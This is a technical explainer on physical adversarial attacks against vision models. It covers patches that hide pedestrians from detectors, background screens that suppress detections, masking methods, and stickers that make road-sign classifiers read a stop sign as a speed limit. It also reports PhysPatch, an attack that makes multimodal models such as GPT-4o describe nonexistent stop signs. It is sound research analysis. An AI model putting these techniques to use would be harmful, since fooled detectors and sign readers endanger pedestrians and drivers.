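J is the attack's ordinary loss, P₁ is the patch after the first stage, P is the patch as it changes in the second, and B blurs a patch so that only coarse shapes remain. The sum covers several strengths of blur, each with its own weight σ. Blurring removes fine texture, so the optimisation can change that texture without penalty. In close images the method also applies smaller pieces of the patch, which makes it harder for them to alter the overall pattern. Together these changes raised average success in simulation to 73%.

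Poor simulation of distance was the bigger problem. Earlier attacks simulated a distant patch by shrinking the image, but in real photographs haze also shifts colours towards that of the sky, and the camera blurs the image and automatically adjusts its sharpness and contrast. Cheng and colleagues fitted a model of these effects to photographs of prints taken from 4 to 40 m away. They then had people hold printed patches, 72 by 50 cm, at seven distances from 3.5 to 41 m. The average success rate against YOLOv5, a detector from 2020, was 22% with neither improvement, 65% with better simulation, and 74% when the conflict was also resolved. These rates count every person the detector missed, including any it would have missed without the patch.

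In a further test at other distances, they also photographed people without a patch, which shows how much the average conceals:

| Distance | 5 m | 9 m | 15 m | 21 m | 28 m | 38 m | 45 m | 50 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed with the patch | 39% | 41% | 98% | 93% | 97% | 73% | 65% | 100% |
| Missed without a patch | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 2% | 29% | 98% |

The 100% at 50 m is uninformative because the detector missed almost everyone at that distance even without the patch. From 15 to 28 m the patch hid nearly everyone, but at 5 and 9 m the detector still found about three people in five. These results reduce the conflict but don't resolve it. They also undermine the assumption that the first frames in a vote will be correct, since a car approaching this patch would start with a long run of frames in which the detector missed the pedestrian. The photographs were taken with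 a phone and not from a moving car, so they don't show how a complete driving system would respond.

In more recent work, effectiveness still depends on distance. *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models* (2026) reports that its patch was more effective at 1 to 1.5 m than at 0.5 m. Bagley and colleagues built patches from flat regions to withstand resizing, but found that the pattern could not be too coarse. In the image files, patches with fewer than about 1,000 regions worked poorly, and adding regions beyond that number brought no improvement.

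They then showed the patches on a screen in front of life-size cardboard figures, with the camera 2 to 9 m away. Their patches beat an older design at most distances, but the effect still tended to shrink as the camera moved back, with large jumps between distances. The effect varied just as irregularly with angle. They expected it to weaken steadily as the camera moved up to 45° to either side, but it did so only roughly and sometimes remained strong at the extremes. Jumps like these are easy to miss because most studies test only a few separate distances or viewpoints, as *AdvScene* (2026) points out.

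## The changing background

When the camera moves, the background (everything in the image except the attacked object) changes too. It poses three problems for an attacker, and each needs its own solution.

The attacker usually can't alter the background, and so loses any part of a digital perturbation that falls outside the object. The background also varies with viewpoint and time, even if the object stays still. Suppose a camera is 1 m from a mug and a wall is 2 m behind the mug. If the camera moves 10 cm to the right, the part of the wall directly behind the mug shifts 20 cm to the left, more than twice the width of an ordinary mug. Even an attacker who had painted the wall would have computed the pattern for one alignment of wall and mug. The background can also change while the camera is still, for example when somebody opens a door or walks past.

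The model also uses the background as evidence about the object. It is more likely to label an object a mug on a desk than on a bathroom shelf. A sticker that only just outweighs the evidence for "mug" in one room may therefore fail in another, even though the mug and the sticker are the same. This can happen even if the attacker confined the perturbation to the mug from the start.

### What the lost pixels were worth

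In the linear example with 10,000 pixel values, changing each value by 8/255 raised the score by about 3.1. If the object covers 15% of the pixels and a different scene replaces the rest, only 1,500 of the changes remain:

1,500 × 0.01 × 0.031 ≈ 0.47

To get back to 3.1 using the object alone, the attacker must make each change about 6.7 times as large (1/0.15). This raises it from 8/255 to about 53/255, a fifth of the range from black to white.

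This calculation assumes the weights are spread evenly over the image. If the object's pixels, 15% of the image, carried half of the total weight, the remaining shift would be about 1.6, and changes of 16/255 would restore the full shift. If they carried only 5% of the weight, the attacker would need changes of 160/255, which would push many pixels past black or white. Cropping helps the attacker by raising the object's share of the classifier's input, while distance lowers that share for a detector that works on the whole frame.

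The new background also contributes to the score. Suppose the label changes when the score rises above zero, and the clean mug scores −0.4 on a desk and −0.9 in a kitchen. A perturbation that adds 0.47 then changes the label on the desk but not in the kitchen. The perturbation adds the same amount in both places in the linear model, but in a deep network that amount can change with the background too.

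### How much models rely on the background

In *Noise or Signal* (2020), Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues measured this reliance with photographs from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled images. They sorted the photographs into nine broad classes, such as dog and vehicle, then cut out the objects and pasted them onto backgrounds from other photographs. In one version, each new background came from the object's own class, and in another it came from a class chosen at random. Both versions have the same rough edges from cutting and pasting, so the difference in a classifier's accuracy between them, which the paper calls the background gap, measures the effect of the misleading background.

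ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier, labelled 96.2% of the original photographs correctly. Its accuracy fell to 82.3% when the backgrounds were replaced with others from the right class, and to 76.3% when they were replaced with random ones. The random backgrounds therefore lowered accuracy by 6 points compared with backgrounds from the right class. Compared with the original photographs, they lowered it by about 20 points, but about 14 of those were lost even when the new background fit.

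The gap was 6 to 14 points for the five models trained on ImageNet's own detailed classes, and 13 to 22 points for five models trained on the nine broad ones. ResNet-50's gap was 6 points with the detailed classes and 14 with the broad ones, so reliance on the background depends on training as well as the model's design. Xiao and colleagues found that neither finer classes nor more training images explained much of the difference.

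Deliberately chosen backgrounds can mislead a classifier more often than random ones. For 87.5% of the objects, at least one background made the classifier output the background's class instead of the object's. One insect background did this to 52% of the objects that weren't insects. The backgrounds were ordinary pieces of photographs, with no computed perturbation. A change of scene can therefore help an attacker as well as hurt. But if the clean object is also mislabelled in that scene, the case doesn't count towards the attack success rate.

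More recent tests show the same reliance. In *How Far Is Too Far?*, Bersch, Tran and Roig (2026) graded the mismatch between object and scene instead of comparing only matching and random backgrounds. They removed the objects from 1,137 photographs, filled the holes, and pasted in objects from 918 classes. They then ranked each pairing by the distance between the inserted object's class and the removed object's class. In all 35 models, accuracy fell as this distance grew, by 9 to 19 points from the closest pairings to the farthest. The models they discuss by name were designed before 2025.

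Bersch and colleagues calculated distance from the internal weights of ten trained classifiers, so two classes are close if classifiers represent them similarly. When they used distances from WordNet, a database that arranges words by meaning, accuracy did not decline steadily with distance. With a minority of backgrounds, more often scenes connected with people than scenes of nature, accuracy rose as the object became less related to the background. An attacker therefore can't predict from common sense which new scene will weaken a perturbation.

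They also examined a Vision Transformer, a model that divides the image into small tiles and combines the evidence from them. In some of its errors, many tiles indicated the correct object but the final label was wrong. The correct label was among the model's top five in 98.7% of these cases. In most of the additional errors at greater distances, however, few tiles indicated the object.

Newer training methods have not removed the background gap. *LeVLJEPA* (2026) reports that its model, trained on images paired with text, reached 91.0% accuracy with backgrounds from the right class and 79.8% with random ones. This 11-point gap is within the range from 2020, though the other models in the comparison were affected more. *Two-stage Vision Transformers and Hard Masking offer Robust Object Representations* (2025) found that DINOv2, a model with more advanced pre-training, had a larger gap than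 ordinary networks trained only on ImageNet. The paper's own design, which uses masking, reduced the gap to 2.4 points.

Models that answer questions about images also make mistakes when an object doesn't suit its surroundings. In *ORIC*, Li, Ling and colleagues (2025) changed the object named in 50 questions about whether an object was present, choosing replacements that made the scene misleading. For a photograph of a baseball field, "Is there a baseball bat?" became "Is there a vehicle?" GPT-5's F1 score, which penalises both missed and invented objects, fell from 100 to about 61. GPT-5 scored 79 on their full benchmark of 2,000 questions.

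This is weaker evidence about backgrounds than the pasting experiments, because Li and colleagues changed the object in the question, not the image. The new object may have been harder to find. In the full benchmark, the questions about objects that were present were also only about the smaller half of the objects in each image.

*Concept Regions Matter* (2025), a study of image-and-text models, warns that a fall in accuracy may partly reflect confusion between similar classes rather than the effect of the background. The nine broad classes that Xiao and colleagues used reduce this problem, but a test with hundreds of classes is more prone to it.

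All of these experiments used clean objects, so they don't measure how often a working perturbation fails when the scene changes. They are still good evidence that the margin a perturbation has to overcome differs from scene to scene.

### Attacks placed in the background

Sometimes the attacker controls part of the background, such as a poster on a wall or a screen behind the object. Because the model relies on the object's surroundings, they can then attack the object without touching it.

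In *Role of Spatial Context in Adversarial Robustness for Object Detection*, Saha, Subramanya and colleagues (2019) pasted adversarial patches into the top left corner of image files. They computed one patch to hide each of 20 object categories and tested it on images they had not used to compute it. Each patch covered less than 6% of the image and never overlapped an object of the category it was meant to hide. The patches lowered the mean average precision of YOLOv2, an early version of the YOLO detector, from 76.9 to 56.2 on a scale of 0 to 100. A detector scores higher on this measure when it finds more objects and adds fewer false boxes.

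Results for individual object classes varied widely around the average. The score for aeroplanes fell from 79 to 30, while the score for dining tables hardly changed. In a related test with a separate patch for each image, plain white patches and patches of random noise had no effect, so covering the corner alone doesn't explain the result.

Saha and colleagues attribute the patch's effect on distant objects to the detector's receptive field, the region of the image that can influence a particular output. In YOLOv2 this region spans the whole image, so a patch in one corner can affect a box on the far side. When they rebuilt the network with a smaller receptive field, the score was 59.6 with or without the patch, but this was 17 points below the original detector's score on clean images. When they instead penalised influence from outside an object's box during training, the clean score stayed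 high, at 76.1, and the score under attack rose from 56.2 to 64.8.

Lee and Kolter (2019), in *On Physical Adversarial Patches for Object Detection*, computed a single patch meant to hide every object in an image from a detector, wherever the patch appeared. The patch lowered YOLOv3's mean average precision from 55.4 to 13.8 when they counted almost every box the detector proposed. It lowered the score from 40.9 to 7.2 when they counted only boxes with a confidence of at least 0.5, the usual setting for live video. They placed the patch at random, so it may sometimes have covered part of an object, and some of the drop could come from that obstruction.

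Lee and Kolter also printed the patch on ordinary paper and showed it to a webcam in natural light. It suppressed detections, including those of moving objects as long as the patch itself stayed still. It had less effect on objects farther away and failed to hide some that the detector had found with high confidence. They give no success rates for the printed patch, so their demonstration shows that the attack is possible but not how reliable it is.

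*Attack Anything* goes further and replaces the entire background. Lian, Mei and colleagues (2024), in *Attack Anything*, keep the pixels of the objects and fill the rest of the image with one computed pattern, which they optimise over a large set of photographs. For the physical test, they displayed the pattern on an LED screen, stood a bottle of cola in front of it and filmed the scene. These are the shares of video frames in which four detectors found the bottle:

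| Detector | Clean background | Random noise on the screen | Pattern computed for that detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv5x | 100% | 85% | 0% |
| YOLOv3 | 100% | 47% | 5% |
| Faster R-CNN | 100% | 43% | 14% |
| Swin Transformer | 100% | 99% | 4% |

The computed patterns work, but random noise alone also hid the bottle from YOLOv3 and Faster R-CNN in more than half of the frames. Part of the patterns' effect on these two detectors therefore comes from putting the bottle in front of any busy, unfamiliar background.

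Lian and colleagues say that their patterns transfer well between models, but their results are mixed. Some patterns hid the bottle from almost every detector they tried. But when the pattern was computed for the older SSD detector, YOLOv3 found the bottle in every frame, more often than it did in front of noise. On image files, the pattern computed for YOLOv5x lowered that detector's mean average precision from 69 to 26. Patterns computed for other detectors lowered it only to between 48 and 57, not far below the 59 that random noise produced.

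The contrast was even sharper with a simulated car. When the pattern was behind the car, YOLOv3 missed the car from all 360 directions, but Faster R-CNN still detected it from 97% of them. When the same pattern covered the car, YOLOv3 detected the car every time. The pattern was optimised to surround objects rather than cover them, so these results don't show that the background is generally the better place for a pattern.

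### Why these attacks work when a whole-image perturbation fails

The most obvious difference is that the pattern physically exists, on a surface that the attacker controls. A patch can also make much larger changes, which compensates for its small area. In the linear example, a patch covering 6% of the image has 600 pixels. If it changes each of them by half the range from black to white, in the direction of its weight's sign, the score rises by

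600 × 0.01 × 0.5 = 3.0

This is almost the same as changing all 10,000 pixels by 8/255. The changes become visible, but the attacker no longer needs to alter the rest of the scene. Large changes also survive the camera better, especially if the pattern is smooth. The detector found the bottle in none of the frames when Lian and colleagues penalised differences between neighbouring pixels, but in 57% of them when they left out the penalty.

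A whole-image perturbation is optimised for one photograph, but the patches that work on new images are optimised over many, so they can't depend on the details of a single scene. Lee and Kolter also varied the patch's position, size, angle and brightness as they computed it.

Lian and colleagues remove much of the background variation. The detector receives the same pattern around the bottle in any room, without the ordinary surroundings that would have supported the correct label. The attack's failures fit this explanation. In the image files, the objects the detector still found were mostly those among other objects, such as a phone in front of a person or people inside a bus. The attack leaves all objects unaltered, so these had familiar surroundings instead of the pattern.

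A real screen gives this control only from some camera positions. Suppose a bottle stands half a metre in front of the centre of a screen 1 m wide, with the camera 2 m from the bottle. Once the camera has moved about 2 m to the side, the ordinary background appears behind the bottle instead of the screen.

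## Masking the object and confining the perturbation to it

Most attackers can't put a screen behind the object, so they can perturb only the object itself. The usual method uses a mask to confine the perturbation to the object from the first step of the optimisation. The mask M is an array the size of the image, with a 1 at each pixel where the perturbation may appear and a 0 everywhere else.

### From a silhouette to a sticker

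Suppose the researcher with the coffee mug starts again. She photographs the mug from several positions and against different backgrounds. She then segments it, marking which pixels in the image belong to the mug, to get a silhouette that includes the handle and excludes the desk. Her mask can be smaller than the silhouette, because she wants a sticker on the side of the mug and no changes to the rim or handle.

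Next she multiplies δ by M, one pixel at a time. In a row of six pixels where the sticker covers the third to the fifth, this gives:

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| δ | 0.2 | −0.1 | 0.3 | −0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| M | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| M·δ | 0 | 0 | 0.3 | −0.3 | 0.2 | 0 |

The multiplication also affects the gradient. Changing δ at the first pixel no longer changes the image, so the gradient there is zero and gradient descent adjusts only the sticker.

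The mug sits in a different place in each photograph, so she shifts, scales and turns M·δ to fit the mug in each one. She then optimises a single δ over all the photographs to produce the target label in as many of them as possible.

Masking during the optimisation can give a different result from cutting the pattern out afterwards. In the linear example with changes of a fixed size, the results are the same, because the best change to one pixel doesn't depend on the others. But if the size can vary, optimising with the mask keeps enlarging the remaining changes until they are large enough. In a deep network the pattern itself may also differ, since the best change to a pixel on the mug depends on the pixels around it.

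### The objective of Robust Physical Perturbations

Eykholt and colleagues built these steps into a method they call Robust Physical Perturbations. For a target label t, it solves

minimise λ‖M·δ‖ + NPS + E[ J(f(xᵢ + Tᵢ(M·δ)), t) ]

where E stands for the average over a collection of images xᵢ.

The term λ‖M·δ‖ limits the size of the perturbation, as in a digital attack, but counts only the pixels under the mask. The non-printability score (NPS) penalises colours that the printer cannot reproduce.

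The last term contains the attack. Some of the images xᵢ are photographs of the real object at different distances and angles and in different light. Others are versions that software has cropped, brightened or distorted. Eykholt and colleagues included real photographs because simulated changes may miss physical effects. Averaging over the images favours a δ that works in many views over one that works perfectly in a single view.

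The alignment function Tᵢ maps the perturbation from a reference view of the object to the object's position in image xᵢ. If the sign leans 10° to the left in a photograph, Tᵢ rotates the perturbation by 10° too. For a flat sign, Tᵢ can be a homography, which maps a flat surface to its appearance in the camera image. Four matching points, such as the corners of a rectangular sign, are enough to determine it. No homography fits a curved mug exactly, though the error is small for a narrow sticker on the side that faces the camera.

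Suppose a sign is 100 pixels wide in one photograph and 50 in another, and δ puts a dark bar 25 pixels from the sign's left edge in the first. With alignment, the bar lies 12.5 pixels from the edge in the second, which is the same place on the physical sign. Without alignment, it lies 25 pixels from the edge in the second too, which is halfway across the smaller sign, so no single sticker could reproduce the bar in both photographs.

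### Which part of the object to cover

Eykholt and colleagues noticed that the mask's position affected how well an attack worked. They suggested that an object has strong and weak features for classification, and searched for the weak ones in two passes.

The first pass uses a mask that covers the whole sign and measures the size of δ with the ℓ1 norm, the sum of the absolute changes. This norm concentrates the perturbation on a few pixels. For example, suppose a change of one unit raises the score by 2 at pixel A and by 1 at pixel B, and the label changes when the score has risen by 10. Changing A alone by 5 units gives an ℓ1 size of 5, while changing A by 4 and B by 2 gives 6, so the ℓ1 norm favours changing only A. The ℓ2 sizes of the same two perturbations are 5 and about 4.5, so the ℓ2 norm favours spreading the change over both pixels.

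The researchers place a smaller mask where the first pass concentrated the changes. The second pass recomputes δ from scratch under that mask with the ℓ2 norm, which fills the area more evenly. The first pass guides only the placement, and a person decides the mask's final shape. Eykholt and colleagues shaped some of their masks like graffiti because people are used to vandalism on road signs and tend to ignore it.

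How much position matters is less clear than the two-pass search implies. According to *Benchmarking Adversarial Patch Selection and Location* (2025), early patch attacks fixed the patch in a corner or at the object's centre, as if position hardly mattered, and later ones optimised location and pattern together. In *Adversarial Camouflage*, Duan, Ma and colleagues (2020) disguised perturbations as stains, rust or printed logos, and their attacks could succeed with the perturbed region at the object's centre or away from it. But in those examples they raised the strength of the attack until it worked, so a bad position may have needed a stronger pattern.

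Their evidence on size is better. On 2,000 images, enlarging the region from 40 by 40 pixels to 120 by 120 raised the success rate by up to 40%, and strengthening the attack within a fixed region raised it by up to 20%. In this test they chose the positions at random and attacked VGG-19, a classifier from 2014.

### Adding to the pixels or replacing them

The objective above adds M·δ to the image, so the object still shows through the perturbation. An opaque sticker hides what is under it. Many attacks therefore replace the masked pixels with a pattern P:

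x′ = (1 − M)·x + M·P

The new image shows only P where M is 1 and only the original where M is 0. At the sticker's edge, one camera pixel may cover part of the sticker and part of the mug. A fractional value such as 0.5 mixes the two, much as the sensor does. Ji and colleagues use this form for their perturbations along the edges of traffic signs.

Adding δ and replacing pixels with P predict different pixel values when the light changes. Suppose a mug reflects 60% of the light and a sticker on it reflects 90%, ignoring the camera's automatic adjustments. In full light their pixel values are 0.6 and 0.9, so the sticker amounts to a δ of 0.3. In half the light, the bare mug drops to 0.3. Adding the same δ then predicts 0.6 for the sticker, and replacement with the same P predicts 0.9. The camera records 0.45, because the sticker darkens along with the mug. Both forms therefore need a brightness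 correction for each image.

Addition suits a poster that covers the whole sign, because the attacker prints the sign's own picture with M·δ already added. Eykholt and colleagues also used addition for stickers. Most of their stickers were black and white, which limits the mismatch, because adding a change large enough to turn any pixel fully black or white gives the same result as replacing the pixel.

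A patch replaces the pixels it covers, so it removes evidence about the object as well as adding a pattern. A test should therefore include an ordinary patch of the same size to show how much of the effect comes from covering the object.

### Where masks come from

Eykholt and colleagues designed their masks by hand. Duan and colleagues did too, but noted that semantic segmentation could automate the choice. Drawing a mask by hand is practical for one sign, because the alignment function can map that mask onto every photograph, but it takes too long for thousands of different objects.

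Bounding boxes are the easiest source of masks, since detector training data already include one for each object. But a mask that filled the entire box would also cover some background. An octagonal stop sign leaves about 17% of its box empty, a round sign 21% and a triangular one 50%. *A Unified Evaluation Framework of Physical Adversarial Robustness* (2026) places a square patch at the centre of each person, and applies it only to image files. A small central patch avoids most of the background but leaves much of the object's surface unused, and perturbing a smaller area requires larger changes within it.

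A segmentation network follows the outline more closely. Older networks learn a fixed list of classes and cannot outline an object outside that list. Promptable segmenters do not have this restriction. In the best known, Segment Anything, the user marks a point on the object or draws a box around it, and the model returns a mask. Ji and colleagues report that it was trained on 11 million images and 1.1 billion masks. *Universal Cross-Prompt Adversarial Attacks on Promptable Concept Segmentation* (2026) describes its successor, SAM3, which also accepts text and returns a mask for each frame of a video. The paper presents perturbations that stop SAM3 from segmenting the object, so a segmenter can itself be attacked.

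Ji and colleagues show that a segmentation mask can need further processing. They wanted a narrow ring along the edge of each traffic sign, so that the number or arrow in the middle would stay readable. Segment Anything sometimes also outlined the text and symbols inside the sign, which would have produced several rings. They therefore kept only the largest outer contour, filled it in, and built the ring by shrinking and expanding the filled shape. The ring took up less than 10% of the image on average. On digital images, the attack's best success rates were between 80% and 92%, depending on the classifier, and wider rings worked better.

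Faces need a different approach because an attacker usually has to keep the eyes and mouth clear. *Human-Imperceptible Physical Adversarial Attack for NIR Face Recognition Models* (2025) locates the main facial landmarks and uses them to build a mask of the cheeks, forehead and similar areas.

A renderer produces images from a three-dimensional model, so it can identify the surface at each pixel without segmentation. *Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Based Cargo Occupancy Estimation via Differentiable 3D Simulation* (2025) traces rays from a simulated camera into a truck trailer and collects the points where they meet a surface. It discards surfaces that are too small or that the camera sees almost edge-on, and puts the patch at one of the remaining points.

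Lou, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *R-PGA*, combine a renderer with Segment Anything to design camouflage for vehicles. They use one mask for the whole vehicle and another for the part that will carry the camouflage, which they mark beforehand with plain stickers, for instance red ones. Segment Anything cuts the vehicle out of the photographs, and the cut-outs serve to build a three-dimensional model of it. The final image takes the camouflaged area from the renderer, the rest of the vehicle from the photograph, and everything outside the vehicle from a separately generated background:

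image = M·foreground + (1 − M)·background

Here M is the mask of the whole vehicle. Lou and colleagues had also tried to reconstruct the entire scene, including its materials and light. Too few photographs covered the outer parts of the scene, and the errors there reinforced one another until the reconstruction failed. Segmentation let them leave those parts out. Segmentation also makes it easy to change the background during the optimisation. Duan and colleagues did this by placing their perturbed objects on randomly chosen backgrounds.

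An attack can also apply the mask to the loss instead of the perturbation. This matters in attacks on semantic segmentation models, which label every pixel, because a small object contributes little to a loss summed over the whole picture. *SwitchPatch* (2025) gives extra weight to the pixels of the object under attack. In one scenario, removing this weighting cut the attack's success rate from 83.1% to 10.7% on SegFormer, but only from 90.3% to 87.8% on the older DeepLabV3.

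### Letting the optimisation choose the shape

In all of these methods the mask is fixed before the optimisation starts. Some recent attacks change it along the way.

*PhysPatch* (Guo, Jia and colleagues, 2025) attacks multimodal models, which answer questions about images, in driving scenes. The method first divides the scene into numbered regions, and the multimodal model GPT-4o picks one where somebody could plausibly attach a patch. The method then gives every pixel a value that is highest at the centre of that region and fades outwards. Pixels above a threshold form the mask. At each step, the values rise wherever the gradient indicates that covering the pixel would help the attack. The threshold rises too, so the mask shrinks towards the most useful pixels until it reaches a set size.

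The attack was meant to make models describe a stop sign in 992 driving photographs that contained none. It succeeded on 40.3% of the images with GPT-4o and 14.5% with Claude Sonnet 4, both since superseded. Two older patch methods stayed below 2% on both models. But another recent attack reached 34.3% and 13.4%, so most of the improvement over the older patches probably comes from better loss functions rather than the adaptive mask.

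Wang, Yong and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Fourier shapes to probe the geometric world of deep neural networks*, fix the colour of the patch and optimise only its outline. They describe the outline as a sum of circular motions at different speeds:

F(s) = Σ cₖ·e^(iks), for k from −K to K

As s runs from 0 to 2π, the point F(s) travels once around the outline. Each complex number cₖ sets the size and starting angle of one of the circular motions that add up to F(s). The slow motions give the overall shape, and the fast ones add detail. When K is 10, the outline depends on 21 complex numbers, or 42 real numbers.

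To turn the outline into a mask, they calculate for each pixel how many times the outline winds around it. This winding number W is 1 inside a simple closed curve and 0 outside. An outline that crosses itself can give other values, such as −1 or 2, so they take the absolute value and cap it at 1:

M = min(1, |W|)

They approximate W with a sum that changes smoothly as the outline moves, so gradient descent can adjust the numbers cₖ directly. Penalties stop the fast motions from producing spikes.

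The attack used a plain white patch centred on a person to target the detector YOLOv3. In one example, a rectangle, an ellipse, a triangle and a star of similar area left the detector's confidence at 93% to 95%, while the optimised outline lowered it to 15.9%, so covering the person can't explain the effect in that image. Across 140 images, more detailed outlines worked better.

Wang and colleagues argue that a shape should survive lighting and camera changes better than a pattern of colours. This is plausible for the large curves, since blur hardly affects a wide white area, but less so for the fine detail that made the outlines more effective. They tested only image files. In a related experiment, they used an outline to isolate the part of an image that a classifier relies on, and detailed outlines sometimes grew thin tails into the background. An attacker working with a real object would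 have to cut such tails off.

### What a wrong mask does

If the mask extends past the edge of the object, the optimisation uses background pixels that the attacker can't alter. Suppose a tenth of the masked pixels lie on the wall behind the mug. In the linear model with equal weights, cutting the sticker to fit the mug removes a tenth of its effect. The loss can be larger with an ℓ1 penalty, because the perturbation may be concentrated on those pixels.

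The ring that Ji and colleagues built may have this problem. They expanded the sign's shape as well as shrinking it, so part of the ring could lie just beyond the metal. Their physical test would not have revealed the error if the printed pictures included the sign's surroundings, because that part of the ring would have been printed too.

A missed occlusion has the opposite effect on the training images. If a branch hides a third of a sign in one photograph but the mask ignores it, the software paints the perturbation over the branch. The optimisation then treats the full pattern as visible in a view where a camera would see only two thirds of it. The remedy is a second array Vᵢ for each photograph, with a 0 wherever something blocks the view:

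xᵢ + Vᵢ·Tᵢ(M·δ)

Fractional values can mark pixels that leaves only partly cover. A renderer can compute Vᵢ exactly for the objects in its model, but it cannot account for a branch missing from that model.

Even when a mask fits the object perfectly, an inaccurate crop can shift the perturbation within the model's input. In a crop 128 pixels wide, a 5% error moves the whole pattern by about 6 pixels. The sign moves with it, so a classifier that tolerates such shifts in clean signs may still give the wrong label, but perhaps not the one the attacker wanted.

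### The road-sign experiments

Eykholt and colleagues tested their method on two of their own classifiers. LISA-CNN recognised 17 kinds of American road sign with 91% accuracy on its test images. GTSRB-CNN, which they trained on German signs with American stop signs swapped in, reached 95.7%.

They made three kinds of perturbation for the stop sign. The first was a poster the size of the sign, with faint changes over its whole surface. The second was a set of stickers shaped like the words "LOVE" and "HATE" to imitate graffiti, and the third was a set of rectangular black and white stickers that looked like abstract art. For a right-turn sign, they made a poster in which the mask covered only the arrow. They then photographed each sign from 15 combinations of distance and angle, from 1.5 to 12 m away and up to 60° to the side.

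| Object | Perturbation | Classifier | Target label | Photographs with the target label | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop sign | Poster | LISA-CNN | Speed limit 45 | 15 of 15 | 100% |
| Stop sign | Graffiti stickers | LISA-CNN | Speed limit 45 | 10 of 15 | 66.67% |
| Stop sign | Abstract stickers | LISA-CNN | Speed limit 45 | 15 of 15 | 100% |
| Stop sign | Abstract stickers | GTSRB-CNN | Speed limit 80 | 12 of 15 | 80% |
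| Right-turn sign | Poster, arrow only | LISA-CNN | Stop | 11 of 15 | 73.33% |
| Microwave | One sticker | Inception v3 | Phone | 9 of 10 | 90% |
| Coffee mug | One sticker | Inception v3 | Cash machine | 10 of 14 | 71.4% |

LISA-CNN labelled the clean signs correctly from every position. The graffiti stickers produced the target label in every photograph taken from farther than 3 m, but failed in four of the five from 1.5 m and one from 3 m. Eykholt and colleagues suggest that mismatched regions may have lowered the success rate, which would make this a case of mask error.

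The success rates don't show how narrow some of the successes were. For the sign with abstract stickers, viewed from 1.5 m and 45° to the side, LISA-CNN's confidence was 0.37 in the target label and 0.31 in the correct one. The stop-sign poster succeeded by a wider margin, with an average confidence of about 0.81 in the target label.

For the right-turn sign, Eykholt and colleagues increased λ to keep the change to the arrow subtle. The classifier also misclassified the four photographs that did not receive the target label, labeling three of them as another warning sign.

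For the drive-by test, they fixed a phone to a car and filmed the stop sign while driving toward it at up to 32 km/h, from about 76 m away until the car had passed it. They cropped the sign from every tenth frame and classified it. The clean sign was classified correctly every time. With the poster, LISA-CNN gave the target label in 100% of these frames. With the abstract stickers, the rate was 84.8% for LISA-CNN and 87.5% for GTSRB-CNN. Wrong labels this frequent would usually win the majority vote over recent frames that Lu and colleagues had expected to protect a car.

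### How far these results reach

The road-sign classifiers were small even for 2017. LISA-CNN had three convolutional layers and only 17 output classes, and it misclassified 9% of its clean test images. The microwave and mug tests partly address this limitation because they used Inception v3, a much larger network that other people had trained to distinguish 1,000 classes. But they cover only 24 photographs of two objects, taken from shorter distances than in the road-sign tests. The mug attack missed its target class in four photographs, all taken from 61 cm or farther, though the classifier still mislabeled the mug as a pitcher in each.

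Cropping is a more serious limit, because the rates above depend on crops made by hand. With partly random crops, the average targeted success rate of the abstract stickers fell to 70% for LISA-CNN and 60% for GTSRB-CNN. The untargeted rates were 90% and 100%, so the stickers caused an error more often than they produced the chosen label, and any error in classifying a stop sign is dangerous.

They did not control the lighting either, which ranged from indoor to outdoor. This makes the test more realistic, but when a single photograph fails, nobody can tell whether the angle or the light was responsible. They also compared the stickered sign only with a clean one, not with a sign carrying ordinary stickers of the same shape. Merely covering part of the sign is unlikely to produce one particular speed limit 15 times out of 15, so the targeted results are still convincing. The untargeted results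 may be due more to the stickers hiding part of the sign.

Finally, these were white-box attacks, which can be less successful on classifiers other than the one they were designed for. When Ji and colleagues tested printed signs in 2025, the success rate fell from 78.3% on the classifier they had attacked to between 43% and 52% on three others.

A detector needs no hand-made crop, but Evtimov, Eykholt and colleagues (2017) explain in *Physical adversarial examples against deep neural networks* that it processes the whole scene and can use the object's position and surroundings as evidence. A perturbation computed with the sign in one part of the image will therefore probably fail when the sign appears in another. They extended the method to make the stickers work wherever the sign appeared, which required simulating a wider range of conditions than for a classifier. In their videos, the YOLO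 detector missed the stop sign in almost all frames until the camera was about a metre away. The same stickers also worked on Faster R-CNN, though less well.

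## Optimising over many simulated conditions

Eykholt and colleagues averaged their objective over a set of images that included real photographs, which required photographing the sign from many distances and angles. Expectation over transformation (EOT) simulates the conditions in software instead. *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues, 2017) introduced the method to make a single perturbation work over a range of views.

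### The formula and one step of the optimisation

Let g be one change in viewing conditions, such as a rotation by 10° with slightly less light, and let G be the range from which the software draws such changes at random. For a target label t, EOT solves

minimise E[ J(f(g(x + δ)), t) + λ‖g(x + δ) − g(x)‖ ], with g drawn from G

where E is the average over the draws. A digital attack computes its loss on x + δ itself, but here the model only ever receives a transformed version. The size of the perturbation is also measured after the transformation, because that is what a viewer would see. Athalye and colleagues measured it in a colour space where equal distances look roughly equal to people.

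One step of the optimisation runs in this order:

1. The software samples a batch of conditions, for example 40 combinations of size, rotation, brightness and noise.
2. It applies each combination to the current perturbed image, which gives 40 different pictures.
3. It runs the model on every picture, works out how each loss responds to the values in δ, and averages the 40 gradients.
4. It changes δ slightly in the direction that lowers the average loss, and clips the result to valid pixel values.

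The next step draws new conditions, so δ can't adapt to a single batch. The third action requires tracing the gradient back through the transformation. This is easy for rotation and resizing, because each pixel of the new picture is a weighted sum of old ones. If a pixel takes 70% of its value from one point on a sticker and 30% from the point beside it, 70% of its gradient goes to the first point and 30% to the second.

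### A compromise across three views

Suppose a sticker has three stripes, and the attacker may lighten or darken each by one unit. The model is linear, but the weight it gives each stripe depends on where the camera stands. The last two columns show how much each pattern raises the score:

| View | Weight of stripe 1 | Weight of stripe 2 | Weight of stripe 3 | Best pattern for the front (+1, −1, +1) | Compromise (+1, +1, +1) |
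|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Front | 4 | −3 | 2 | 9 | 3 |
| Left | 1 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 7 |
| Right | 2 | 2 | −1 | −1 | 3 |
| Average | 2.33 | 0.67 | 1.33 | 3 | 4.33 |

Suppose the label changes when the score rises by more than 2. The first pattern then works only from the front, where it raises the score far more than necessary. EOT uses the average weights, which are all positive, so it lightens every stripe. The resulting pattern raises the score only a third as much from the front, but it works from all three positions.

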